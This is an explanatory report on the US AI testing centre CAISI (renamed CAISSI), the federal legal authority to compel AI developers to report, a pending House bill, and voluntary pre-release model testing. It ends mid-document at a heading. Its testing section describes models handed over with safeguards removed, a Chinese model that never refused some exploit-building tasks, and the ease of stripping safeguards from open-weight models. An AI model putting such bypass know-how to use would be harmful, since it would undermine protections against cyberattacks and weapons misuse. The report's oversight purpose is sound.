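# The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and federal authority to compel AI reporting

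## What a treaty declaration is and how US agencies get the power to demand one

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the Commerce Department, tests advanced artificial intelligence models for the United States government with the consent of the companies that build them. Since autumn 2026 it has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Congress has passed no statute that requires AI developers as a class to report what they are training, on how many chips, or with what results. Relying on consent can work while the government collects information only for its own use. Under an international treaty on AI, however, the United States would have to report to other states on what private companies on its territory do, and some official would need the power to make those companies provide the information.

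No such treaty exists. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping ended their Washington summit in September 2026 without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*), although US officials had earlier announced plans for an incident line on AI risk. The two governments did agree to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The White House said the leaders also agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*), and CAISI's new name follows the same usage. Officials can run a hotline and a dialogue without collecting anything from companies.

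A treaty that would require company data has so far only been proposed. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants a worldwide halt to the development of AI far beyond human ability. They concede that the political will for it is missing, and its central ban goes much further than anything Washington and Beijing have discussed, but its reporting articles show what a treaty could require governments to declare. Each state would have to report large training runs to an international technical body before they start, including runs by any company within its jurisdiction, and submit a register of its large clusters of AI chips. A government that signed such a treaty would be promising information it does not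 have.

### Declarations and national authorities

A treaty declaration is a report that a treaty requires a state to make about activities on its territory. The state compiles it from its own records and from what its companies tell it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, each member state sends the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) an initial declaration and then annual ones, and a domestic office works with the chemical industry to complete and deliver them on time, as The Trench's *The OPCW and the industry* describes.

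That domestic office, called the national authority, collects declarations at home and deals with the treaty's international organisation. The OPCW explains that a member state may give the task to an existing department or set up a new agency. The authority may run everything itself or act as a go-between for the ministries that do the work. A country with little chemical industry can manage with one or two people in a ministry.

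A country's national authority for a treaty does not necessarily have the power to make companies report. In the United States, the State Department is the national authority for the chemical treaty. OpenJurist's *22 USC 6711* makes the department the "focal point" for liaison with the OPCW and other member states, and has it carry out the statute together with an interagency group. The liaison role does not in itself allow the department to demand a factory's production figures. Who should send an AI declaration abroad and who could compel a developer to provide its contents are therefore separate questions.

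The chemical treaty creates obligations between states, and domestic law has to extend them to firms, so a state's signature alone does not give its agencies the power to demand declarations from companies. The OPCW explains that national implementing measures matter a great deal because the Convention covers private chemical firms as well as government plants. Article VII requires each member to pass laws that bind individuals and companies, which Congress did by statute in 1998.

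### Statute, delegation and regulation

A US federal agency can require things of people only if it has been granted the power to do so. Usually, Congress first passes a statute that permits or requires some action. Congress may give the power directly to an agency or, as in many national-security statutes, to the President, who then delegates it to a department head, commonly by executive order (a written directive to the executive branch). The agency then issues a regulation, a detailed rule with the force of law that specifies who must do what, by when and in what form.

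*Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a guide written for the Congressional Research Service, uses the Defense Production Act as an example of delegation. This Korean War statute, passed in 1950, lets the President direct and study industry for national defence. One part authorises the President to require companies to put defence contracts ahead of other work. In April 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, President Trump issued an order finding that meat and poultry met the statute's criteria and delegating the power over food-supply contracts to the Secretary of Agriculture. In September 2024 the Commerce Department relied on the same statute when it proposed amending its industrial survey regulations to require leading AI developers and cloud providers to report on their development work, their cybersecurity and their tests for dangerous capabilities (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Commerce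 Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers*, 2024).

Companies can challenge such a rule in court. The Administrative Procedure Act typically requires agencies to publish a proposal and invite comment before they act, and it lets courts set aside agency action that conflicts with the governing statute. The Supreme Court has held that the act does not apply to the President, so challengers usually sue the officials who carry out the President's order.

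### What an executive order cannot do alone

A President can order the Commerce Department to ask AI companies for information. But an executive order has legal effect outside the government only where it draws on an act of Congress or a power that the Constitution gives the President, so the President needs one of these to require the companies to answer.

The leading case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In 1952 President Harry Truman directed the Secretary of Commerce to seize most of the country's steel mills to keep them running through a strike, because the government thought steel vital to the Korean War. The companies sued, and the Supreme Court held the order unconstitutional because no statute authorised it and Congress had rejected seizure in 1947 as a way of settling labour disputes. Courts still use the framework in Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion. Presidential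 power is greatest where Congress has authorised the act. Where Congress has been silent, there is a "zone of twilight" in which the outcome depends heavily on circumstances. Where the President acts against the expressed or implied will of Congress, presidential power is "at its lowest ebb".

Suppose a President, citing a new AI treaty and no statute, ordered developers to file quarterly reports. If Congress had never addressed the subject, the order would fall in Jackson's "zone of twilight," where the President's authority is uncertain. If Congress had considered compulsory reporting and voted it down, the order would begin to resemble Truman's seizure of the steel mills, which the Supreme Court struck down. An order based on a statute covering such reports would be much easier to defend, and any lawsuit would depend on how broadly the statute can be read.

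The Constitution gives the President the leading role in foreign affairs, and courts allow more latitude there, but a treaty may still need a statute before it has force in domestic law. Richards cites *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018) as a recent example of that latitude. The Supreme Court upheld limits on entry from certain countries and declined to probe the President's reasons closely, but the President was using a statute that, in the Court's words, "exudes deference". A closer parallel to an AI declaration is *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). An international court had ruled against the United States, which had agreed in the United Nations Charter to comply with that court's decisions, and the President issued a memorandum to give the ruling effect at home. The Supreme Court held that the memorandum had no legal force. The Charter's promise was not "self-executing", meaning that courts could not apply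 it as domestic law without a further statute, and Congress had passed none. A treaty could in principle be drafted to be self-executing, but one that followed the chemical model and required its members to pass their own legislation probably would not be.

Congress can also ratify an executive order after the fact if the President's authority to issue it was doubtful. The Supreme Court has found that Congress ratified executive orders by referring to them in later legislation, even in appropriations acts. If a President began collecting AI reports on doubtful legal authority, Congress might therefore strengthen that authority by knowingly funding the programme, though a company could contest it until then.

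Even a lawful executive order is easy to undo. It stays in force when the President who issued it leaves office, but any later President can revoke it immediately and without consulting Congress, unless Congress has written its content into a statute. For example, in 1992 President George H. W. Bush required most federal contracts to include a term making the contractor post a notice that employees need not join a union. President Clinton revoked the order in 1993, President George W. Bush reversed Clinton in 2001, and President Obama reversed Bush in 2009, as the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* also recounts. The executive order that set up AI reporting in 2023 was revoked in January 2025. A final regulation is harder to undo, since the agency must generally repeat the rulemaking procedure and give defensible reasons to repeal it, and a statute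 is harder still. The difference will matter to treaty partners who expect declarations every year.

### Invitation, contract, condition and legal duty

Announcements about AI oversight tend to use "agreement", "requirement" and "commitment" loosely. These words can refer to four different relationships between a government and a company.

CAISI relies on invitations, which a company can decline without legal consequence. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the unit's official description, refers to voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. A company may accept because it wants goodwill or fears regulation if it refuses, but those political pressures can fade.

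A company that signs a contract makes a promise that a court might enforce. The contract binds only that company, on the terms it accepted and for as long as the contract lasts.

A condition attaches to something the company wants from the government, such as an export licence or a sale. The 1992 union notice was one such condition, so a firm that sold nothing to the government could ignore it. Conditions can be very persuasive when the government is a large customer or controls access to foreign markets. Conditions also need legal authority. In 1996 a federal appeals court struck down an executive order that barred the government from contracting with employers who permanently replaced lawful strikers.

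A legal duty applies to everyone in a defined class, whether or not they have signed an agreement or want anything from the government, and it carries a penalty for refusal. If a treaty makes a state answerable for every developer on its territory, the state needs a legal duty, because the developers with the most to hide are the most likely to decline invitations, refuse contracts and go without licences.

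### The agencies and the things they would measure

Five bodies recur in any discussion of who might impose such a duty.

- The Department of Commerce is the cabinet department for trade, industry and technical standards.
- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, is Commerce's measurement and standards agency and does not regulate companies.
- The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), also in Commerce, runs export controls and surveys of defence industries.
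- The State Department conducts foreign relations, including the negotiation of treaties.
- The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, gathers foreign signals intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks.

The models they would be asking about are usually called frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. The phrase has no single legal definition, so each legal instrument has to set its own threshold. Many use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, often abbreviated FLOP for floating-point operations. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require reports from 10^22 upwards. One Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip, performs at most about 10^15 operations a second in a common number format, so sixteen running at that speed would take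 about a week to reach the reporting threshold. Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025.

Compute is a useful measure because a developer can estimate it before training begins, while nobody can say with confidence what a model will be able to do until it exists. But methods improve, so a model trained with a given number of operations next year will be more capable than one trained with the same number today, and a fixed threshold becomes outdated. Scher and colleagues' counting rules include later rounds of training and specify how to count operations in different number formats, so that a company cannot reduce its total by switching format.

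### Seven questions to put to every instrument

Whether a legal power could support an AI declaration depends on seven questions. The table lists each question with what the United States would need under the draft by Scher and colleagues. That draft is a hard test because it demands more than a modest treaty would.

| Question | What the draft treaty would call for |
|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | Any entity in US jurisdiction that plans a training run above 10^22 operations or holds chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s |
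| What can the government ask for? | All training code and data and an estimate of compute; the location, type, number and available serial numbers of chips |
| How often? | Before each run; a chip register within 120 days of the treaty's start and at least every 90 days after; 14 days' notice of chip transfers |
| May officials enter premises? | Yes: US and Chinese inspectors at the training site must approve a reportable run in writing |
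| What is the penalty? | The articles on training and chips set none for companies; domestic law would have to |
| May the information go abroad? | Yes: to the treaty's technical body, which shares information on declared runs with the United States and China |
| When does the power expire? | Not before the agreement does, potentially after decades |

Some of these are more serious than they look. An agency can have full power to collect a company's figures but be forbidden to disclose them, so it could fill in the declaration but not send it. Without a right of entry, officials have to trust a developer's own count of its chips. If a fine is small relative to a large developer's budget, the developer may choose to pay it rather than report. And a power that lapses unless Congress renews it every few years is a poor basis for a promise to other governments that has no end date.

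## The Center for AI Standards and Innovation and its legal powers

CAISI has had three names since 2023. The Commerce Department, not Congress, created it inside NIST by administrative decision and has changed its tasks the same way. Its legal powers are therefore the ones NIST already had.

### From safety institute to "super intelligence"

President Joe Biden's administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023. Its job was to understand and define the risks of AI systems and offer guidance on reducing them, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025). It depended on cooperation from the start, with leading developers voluntarily agreeing to share details of their models with it and follow the administration's testing guidelines, according to a November 2026 Associated Press story on ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting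 to the White House* (2026). The institute remained after President Trump revoked the 2023 reporting order in January 2025, and it kept its name for a few more months.

On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become CAISI. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The institute had never had the power to regulate anyone, so the change did not remove any company's legal duties, but it did change what the staff would work on.

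The announcement made CAISI industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing and joint research, and gave it six tasks, none of which used the word "safety". Much of the list would have suited the old institute, including helping industry develop voluntary standards, signing voluntary agreements with developers, and evaluating models for national security risks, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. But a good part of the list concerned rivalry with other countries. CAISI was to compare American systems with those of adversaries, track the adoption of foreign models, and check those models for backdoors (hidden means of access or control) and other covert behaviour. NBC News Clone's *Trump administration cuts 'Safety' from AI Safety Institute*, an adapted copy of an NBC News report, lists research into foreign influence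 among the new priorities. CAISI was also to represent the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

Observers disagreed about how much this mattered. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics*, saw a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and global competition. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, included a statement welcoming the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Both readings fit the announcement, since the testing work continued but the stated reasons for it changed. The announcement did not change CAISI's legal authority.

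The second renaming, from CAISI to CAISSI, was mostly a change of vocabulary and probably came from an order President Trump signed on 29 September 2026. The order told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, in their letters, websites and policy documents. Stanciuc (2026) explained in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that the order applies the new term to whatever federal law already defines as AI and gave the President's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress. NIST's general page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), had its new title by 30 September. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human ability, so the centre's new name suggests a much narrower subject than the centre covers.

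NIST now lists the same six tasks almost word for word. "SI" has replaced "AI", and in two places "NIST staff" has replaced the Information Technology Laboratory, NIST's computing research arm. The 2025 announcement ended with a promise of regular collaboration with other Commerce bureaus, including BIS, but the current mission text omits it. The change is small, and CAISI and BIS can still work together without that line. But BIS is the part of Commerce with experience of compelling companies to answer, so CAISI would need a partner like it if the government wanted both compulsory reports and technical staff to interpret them.

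### What NIST's statutes allow

Two sections of the United States Code matter most for CAISI's work. The older, 15 U.S.C. 272, descends from the 1901 act that founded NIST as the National Bureau of Standards. It lists NIST's functions, which include keeping the national standards of measurement, helping industry develop measurement methods and technology, comparing the standards used in science and commerce with those the federal government recognises, and coordinating federal agencies' use of private standards. It also authorises the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST's director, to carry out those functions through activities such as building physical standards, testing and calibrating instruments, and studying materials. NIST can do all of this in its own laboratories or with a willing partner.

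Congress added the AI section, 15 U.S.C. 278h-1, through the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. It directs NIST to advance standards and guidelines for AI, support a framework for managing AI risks, and support technical standards for trustworthy systems, including ways to test for bias in training data. To do this, the director may fund measurement research, produce datasets for testing, take part in standards bodies, and enter into contracts and cooperative agreements. The section also required NIST to write a risk management framework for AI but made following it voluntary. NIST published the framework in January 2023.

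These provisions are a sound basis for CAISI's current work, since NIST's authority to do measurement research and make agreements covers testing models that developers hand over voluntarily. However, neither section lets officials demand records or testimony from AI developers, sets a penalty for refusing, or lets NIST staff enter a company's offices or data centres.

It would be hard to persuade a court that the general language implies such a power, partly because Congress has given NIST compulsory powers elsewhere and did so explicitly. Under the National Construction Safety Team Act of 2002, passed after the collapse of the World Trade Center, NIST sends teams to investigate building failures that killed many people or could have. Those teams may enter the site and inspect records, and the director may issue subpoenas. NIST has no equivalent power over AI training runs.

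Section 272 of NIST's founding statute forbids federal, state, local and tribal agencies to regulate companies using information the companies shared with NIST for its work on voluntary cybersecurity standards. It does not affect reporting duties under other laws. The rule reflects an arrangement NIST has long relied on, in which firms speak openly to it because it cannot punish them and regulators can make little use of what it learns. Giving CAISI the power to compel reporting would put that openness at risk, which is a practical reason to give the power to another agency, even if Congress wanted CAISI to do the technical analysis.

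### Money and leadership

The Associated Press gives CAISI's budget as $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. Larger figures circulate, and most of the confusion comes from mixing NIST's money with CAISI's. Congress passed the relevant spending law for fiscal year 2026 in January 2026, along with an explanatory statement of how agencies should divide the funds. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes the statement as directing "no less than $55,000,000" to NIST's AI research and measurement science and "up to $10,000,000" to expanding NIST's AI efforts through CAISI.

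Section 4 of the act, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), gives that statement the same effect on the allocation of funds as a joint statement from House and Senate negotiators. But the words "up to" set no minimum, and the law covered only the year that ended on 30 September 2026. CAISI could receive up to $10 million in that year, about half of one per cent of NIST's $1.85 billion.

CAISI's leadership has also been unsettled. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired them within days. Chris Fall took over but resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). CAISI still had no permanent director in November. By then, members of Congress had begun asking why it had stopped publishing its evaluations.

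OpenAI, one of the companies CAISI tests, has urged policymakers to give the centre more money and backing. On 13 October 2026 Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote to the White House asking it to ensure CAISI has the budget and expertise to keep up with frontier models. They also asked that CAISI, the Department of Energy and the national laboratories have the capacity to test models independently, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach to AI*.

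### The White House and the Super Intelligence Force

In the autumn of 2026, someone in the administration asked CAISI's officials to report informally to a White House office, two former government officials told the Associated Press. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The AP did not identify the office, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, so the terms of the arrangement remain unknown.

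Critics told the Associated Press that political staff might alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the technology industry, including findings on cybersecurity and bioweapons. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, wants nonpartisan or bipartisan technical experts in charge of such policy. The worry is reasonable, though CAISI had little formal independence to lose. It sits inside a department whose secretary the President can dismiss at will, and the April dismissal suggests that CAISI's director is no more secure. The new arrangement seems to remove distance between CAISI and the White House more than it removes legal protection. Findings once passed through NIST and Commerce, where a career official might have objected to changes, but they could now reach the White House first.

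Others think being close to the President could bring the division more prominence and perhaps more money. They have a point about prominence. When President Trump ordered a framework for frontier models in June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave the lead to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks. CAISI might be harder to pass over if it had a patron in the White House. The argument about money is weaker, because Congress decides how much to appropriate and the White House can only ask for more. Nor would the move add legal power, since CAISI's staff have the same authority over developers whether they answer to NIST or to the President's chief of staff.

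If CAISI's measurements went into an American declaration, the other governments in the treaty would want to know whether political appointees in the center's reporting line could revise the measurements first.

On 4 October 2026 President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", a larger body above CAISI, to coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) lists three other members: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The group reports to the President and the chief of staff, Susie Wiles. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) also lists the vice president, the secretaries of defence and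 the Treasury, and David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI. Neither article names anyone from the Commerce Department.

The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) pointed out that the President did not say what powers the Force would have. A task force does not acquire the powers of the agencies its members run. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, can order companies to file reports under its own statute, but only for the purposes Congress set, and it cannot transfer that power to a committee its chairman sits on. For now, the Force has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and determine what the federal government's responsibility should be. The report could recommend compulsory reporting but would not itself impose it.

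### The Obernolte bill

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), H.R. 9363, on 18 June 2026. The bill would give CAISI its own statute. Obernolte introduced it with four colleagues, including Valerie Foushee, a Democrat, and Brian Babin, the Republican chair of the House Science Committee. The committee approved the bill 29–0 a week later, according to its *Full Committee Markup*.

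The bill would require the Secretary of Commerce to establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" within NIST, a fourth name, also abbreviated CAISI. The table assesses the text Obernolte put before the committee, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), against the seven questions that determine whether a power could support a treaty declaration.

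| Question | H.R. 9363 |
|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | The Secretary of Commerce and the centre's director; no company |
| What can the government ask for? | Whatever a developer provides under a voluntary agreement |
| How often? | No schedule for companies; the Secretary reports to Congress every year |
| May officials enter premises? | The bill grants no right of entry |
| What is the penalty? | None; the director receives no "regulatory, rulemaking, or enforcement authority" |
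| May the information go abroad? | The director may share with similar centres in other countries, except those in foreign adversaries |
| When does the power expire? | Five years after enactment |

The bill's main effect would be to make CAISI harder to abolish. A Commerce secretary could no longer close or remake it by announcement, at least for five years. The bill would also expand the work CAISI can do with willing companies. NIST's current mission text has CAISI leading unclassified evaluations, and the bill would also allow classified ones. The director would take part in any White House interagency process on AI policy and could send assessments straight to the National Security Council. CAISI could hire up to 15 technical experts outside the usual civil service rules on appointment and pay. The bill would do less for CAISI's independence. The Secretary would appoint the director,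 who would have no fixed term and no protection against dismissal, and publishing evaluations would be optional.

The bill's confidentiality rules extend the older NIST bargain to AI. Information that a developer gives CAISI would be exempt from public records requests, and CAISI could not publish it without the developer's consent. No federal, state, local or tribal government could use it to regulate the developer's related activities. These rules suit a voluntary programme, because a company will show more of a model to testers who cannot use the results against it, but they fit badly with a treaty. If CAISI learned during a voluntary test that a developer had trained a model above an agreed compute limit, the bill appears to prevent any American regulator from acting on that information. The regulator would have to obtain the same facts another way.

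The bill's rule on foreign sharing raises a similar difficulty. It rules out exchanges with a Chinese counterpart of CAISI, because the bill takes its definition of a foreign adversary from a defence procurement law that names China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, however, information on American training runs would reach Beijing. It is also unclear whether an international organisation counts as a "center or institute" located in another country. A treaty of that kind would need its own provision for sending data abroad.

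The committee debated the centre's funding more than its powers. The bill would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, one year longer than the centre's five-year life. An authorisation lets Congress appropriate money later but does not provide any itself. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that Obernolte called the amount "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI needed. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the limit on technical experts. Babin, in *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*, said the right figure might be higher still, but he did not want a funding dispute to endanger the bill. The committee also gave the centre new work, including setting standards for AI agents and monitoring how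 far AI systems carry out AI research on their own.

One clause allows, but does not require, the Secretary to study whether to move CAISI out of NIST or turn it into a separate Commerce agency, and to recommend "any additional authority" it should have. Any new power would need another act of Congress. Obernolte has also drafted a broader AI bill with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, that would give CAISI a statutory basis, include safety provisions for frontier models and limit state AI laws.

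The committee's vote on 25 June 2026 is the last step listed in the American Institute of Physics' bill tracker, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). To become law, the bill must pass the full House and the Senate, and Congress must override the President's veto if there is one. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses and must be reintroduced.

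## Voluntary testing before release

CAISI tests unreleased models under agreements it negotiates separately with each developer. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first two in August 2024, when CAISI was still called the US AI Safety Institute. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI followed on 5 May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then CAISI had renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reported. Meta, another large American developer, was not among the five.

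### What the companies agreed to

NIST's 2024 announcement called each agreement a memorandum of understanding. Such a memorandum usually records what two parties intend to do and gives neither much legal recourse if the other backs out. The 2026 announcement uses only the word "agreements", so it is unclear whether NIST signed enforceable contracts, which its AI statute would allow.

Under the 2024 agreements, the institute was to receive each company's "major new models" before and after their public release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The 2026 agreements likewise cover evaluation before and after release, as well as joint research. Developers "frequently" give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. A released model will usually refuse to help plan a cyberattack, and a refusal shows that the safeguard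 works but not what the model could do for someone who bypassed it. The word "frequently" suggests that developers decide case by case whether to provide versions with weaker safeguards.

NIST's announcements do not specify how many days before release a company must hand over a model, what counts as a major model, whether testers may see training records, or how much notice a company must give before withdrawing. NIST cannot penalise a refusal, so a company could withhold its best model, or offer only the version it sells to the public, and risk little more than losing goodwill and perhaps a contract dispute.

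The results go to CAISI and to participating evaluators from other agencies. NIST expects the testing to lead to "voluntary product improvements", so developers evidently learn at least some of what the testers find. The public has no right to see the results. The Congressional Research Service notes that the 2024 agreements provided no public transparency about testing and did not include every frontier company. Rozen, reporting for Reuters, found on 11 May that the Commerce Department's link to the 2026 announcement produced an error message and later redirected to CAISI's website.

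Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), published the day CAISI announced the new agreements, reported that the leading laboratories saw a partnership with the government as a way to avoid "more draconian steps". If so, they might be less willing to sign such agreements if the government ruled out compulsion altogether.

### Classified testing and the TRAINS Taskforce

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. The total appears to include evaluations done after release, so it does not show what share of new models CAISI evaluated before release.

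CAISI lacks some of the knowledge these tests need. Its staff can see whether a model will answer a question about a nuclear device, but judging whether the answer would help someone build one requires knowledge of how such devices work, much of which is secret. The Commerce Department therefore set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce in November 2024, chaired by the institute. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the first members as the Defense Department, including the NSA; the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security, including CISA; and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part.

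The members jointly develop tests, assess risks and run red-teaming exercises, in which experts attack a system or try to misuse it to find its weaknesses. Their work covers nuclear and radiological, chemical and biological, cyber and conventional military risks, among others. The 2026 agreements allow testing in classified settings, where evaluators can compare a model's answers with classified information. CAISI's mission is to lead unclassified evaluations, so the classified work probably relies on partners such as the NSA and the national laboratories. That work may also produce findings that the government would have to declassify before reporting them to other countries.

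### GLM-5.2, from download to report

One model CAISI has evaluated is GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. It is an open-weight model, so anyone could download its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it responds. CAISI finished its evaluation on 8 July, 22 days after the release.

According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the testers downloaded the model's weights from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and ran them on their own cloud servers. They used Z.ai's recommended settings and a compressed version of the model that Z.ai seems to offer its customers. To check their setup, they reran two tests for which Z.ai had published scores and reproduced its results.

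The hardest tasks concerned hacking. ExploitBench uses 41 recent security flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model received a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and had up to 300 messages to build the most powerful attack it could. The score is the percentage of milestones the model reached, from lesser ones such as crashing the program to top ones such as running any code it chose. CTF-Archive consists of difficult puzzles from a hacking competition site. In PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private, the model rewrites a working software tool in a different programming language.

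The table shows some of the scores, in per cent, alongside those of three leading American models of the time: Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (building attacks) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting software) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
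| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing reported bugs) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

The four models scored almost the same on the science questions, but on ExploitBench the best of them scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2. How dangerous a model appears therefore depends on the test. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on PortBench it scored well below even the older Opus 4.6. CAISI's result is the better guide because Z.ai could not have prepared its model for a test it had never seen. A government that relied on developers' descriptions of their own models could not check them in this way.

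To combine many tests into one measure, CAISI borrowed a method from the scoring of school examinations, item response theory. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model succeeds is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

CAISI estimated the abilities of 35 models from their results on 15 benchmarks. On its scale, a model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time, and 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten, raising a 50 per cent chance to about 91 per cent. By this measure, GLM-5.2 was about as capable as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. In hacking, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

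CAISI also tested GLM-5.2's safeguards. The model refused most of the openly malicious hacking requests it was given, but it never refused in ten ExploitBench tasks that involved building attacks with no stated malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did. These results probably understate the risk, since anyone who runs a private copy can remove the safeguards.

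CAISI needed nothing from Z.ai for any of this. As Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) explains, users can download and modify an open-weight model and run it without depending on the company that made it. The American models in the table are closed, meaning their weights stay on servers the developer controls, and CAISI reached them through cloud services. For the capability tests, it used versions of all three that the public cannot get, with the developers' outer layer of safeguards switched off. Anthropic and OpenAI must therefore have made these versions available.

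Without developers' help, CAISI could have tested a closed model only after release, as an ordinary customer, with the safeguards on. Even access to a model's full weights would not allow CAISI to determine where the developer trained it or how many chips the developer owns.

### The halt in publication

The Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June 2026, in a story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies put a new executive order into effect. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the White House's national cyber director. The Journal's unnamed sources linked the instruction to fears that people could use advanced models to carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. The sources expected CAISI to keep testing internally.

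The halt was partial. NIST released its *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), dated 17 July. Later that month CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Both reports covered Chinese open-weight models, which any government could download and test for itself, so publishing the results revealed little. In November the GLM-5.2 assessment was still the newest item on the centre's page at NIST.

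Members of both parties objected. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote on 26 June to ask Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, to let CAISI continue its work alongside the NSA and to allow publication "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). Budd argued that open findings help outside researchers, and that CAISI's reports on the Chinese developer DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe models.

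On 13 August, Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to ask Commerce Secretary Lutnick why CAISI had removed documentation about its testing agreements and what justified blocking its reports (*Khanna letter to Commerce on CAISI*, 2026). He also cited reporting that CAISI's latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer included findings on propaganda and censorship, although the administration had told CAISI in its AI Action Plan to study both and publish as appropriate. He set a deadline of 1 September, but an individual member's letter does not oblige a department to reply.

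### Executive Order 14409

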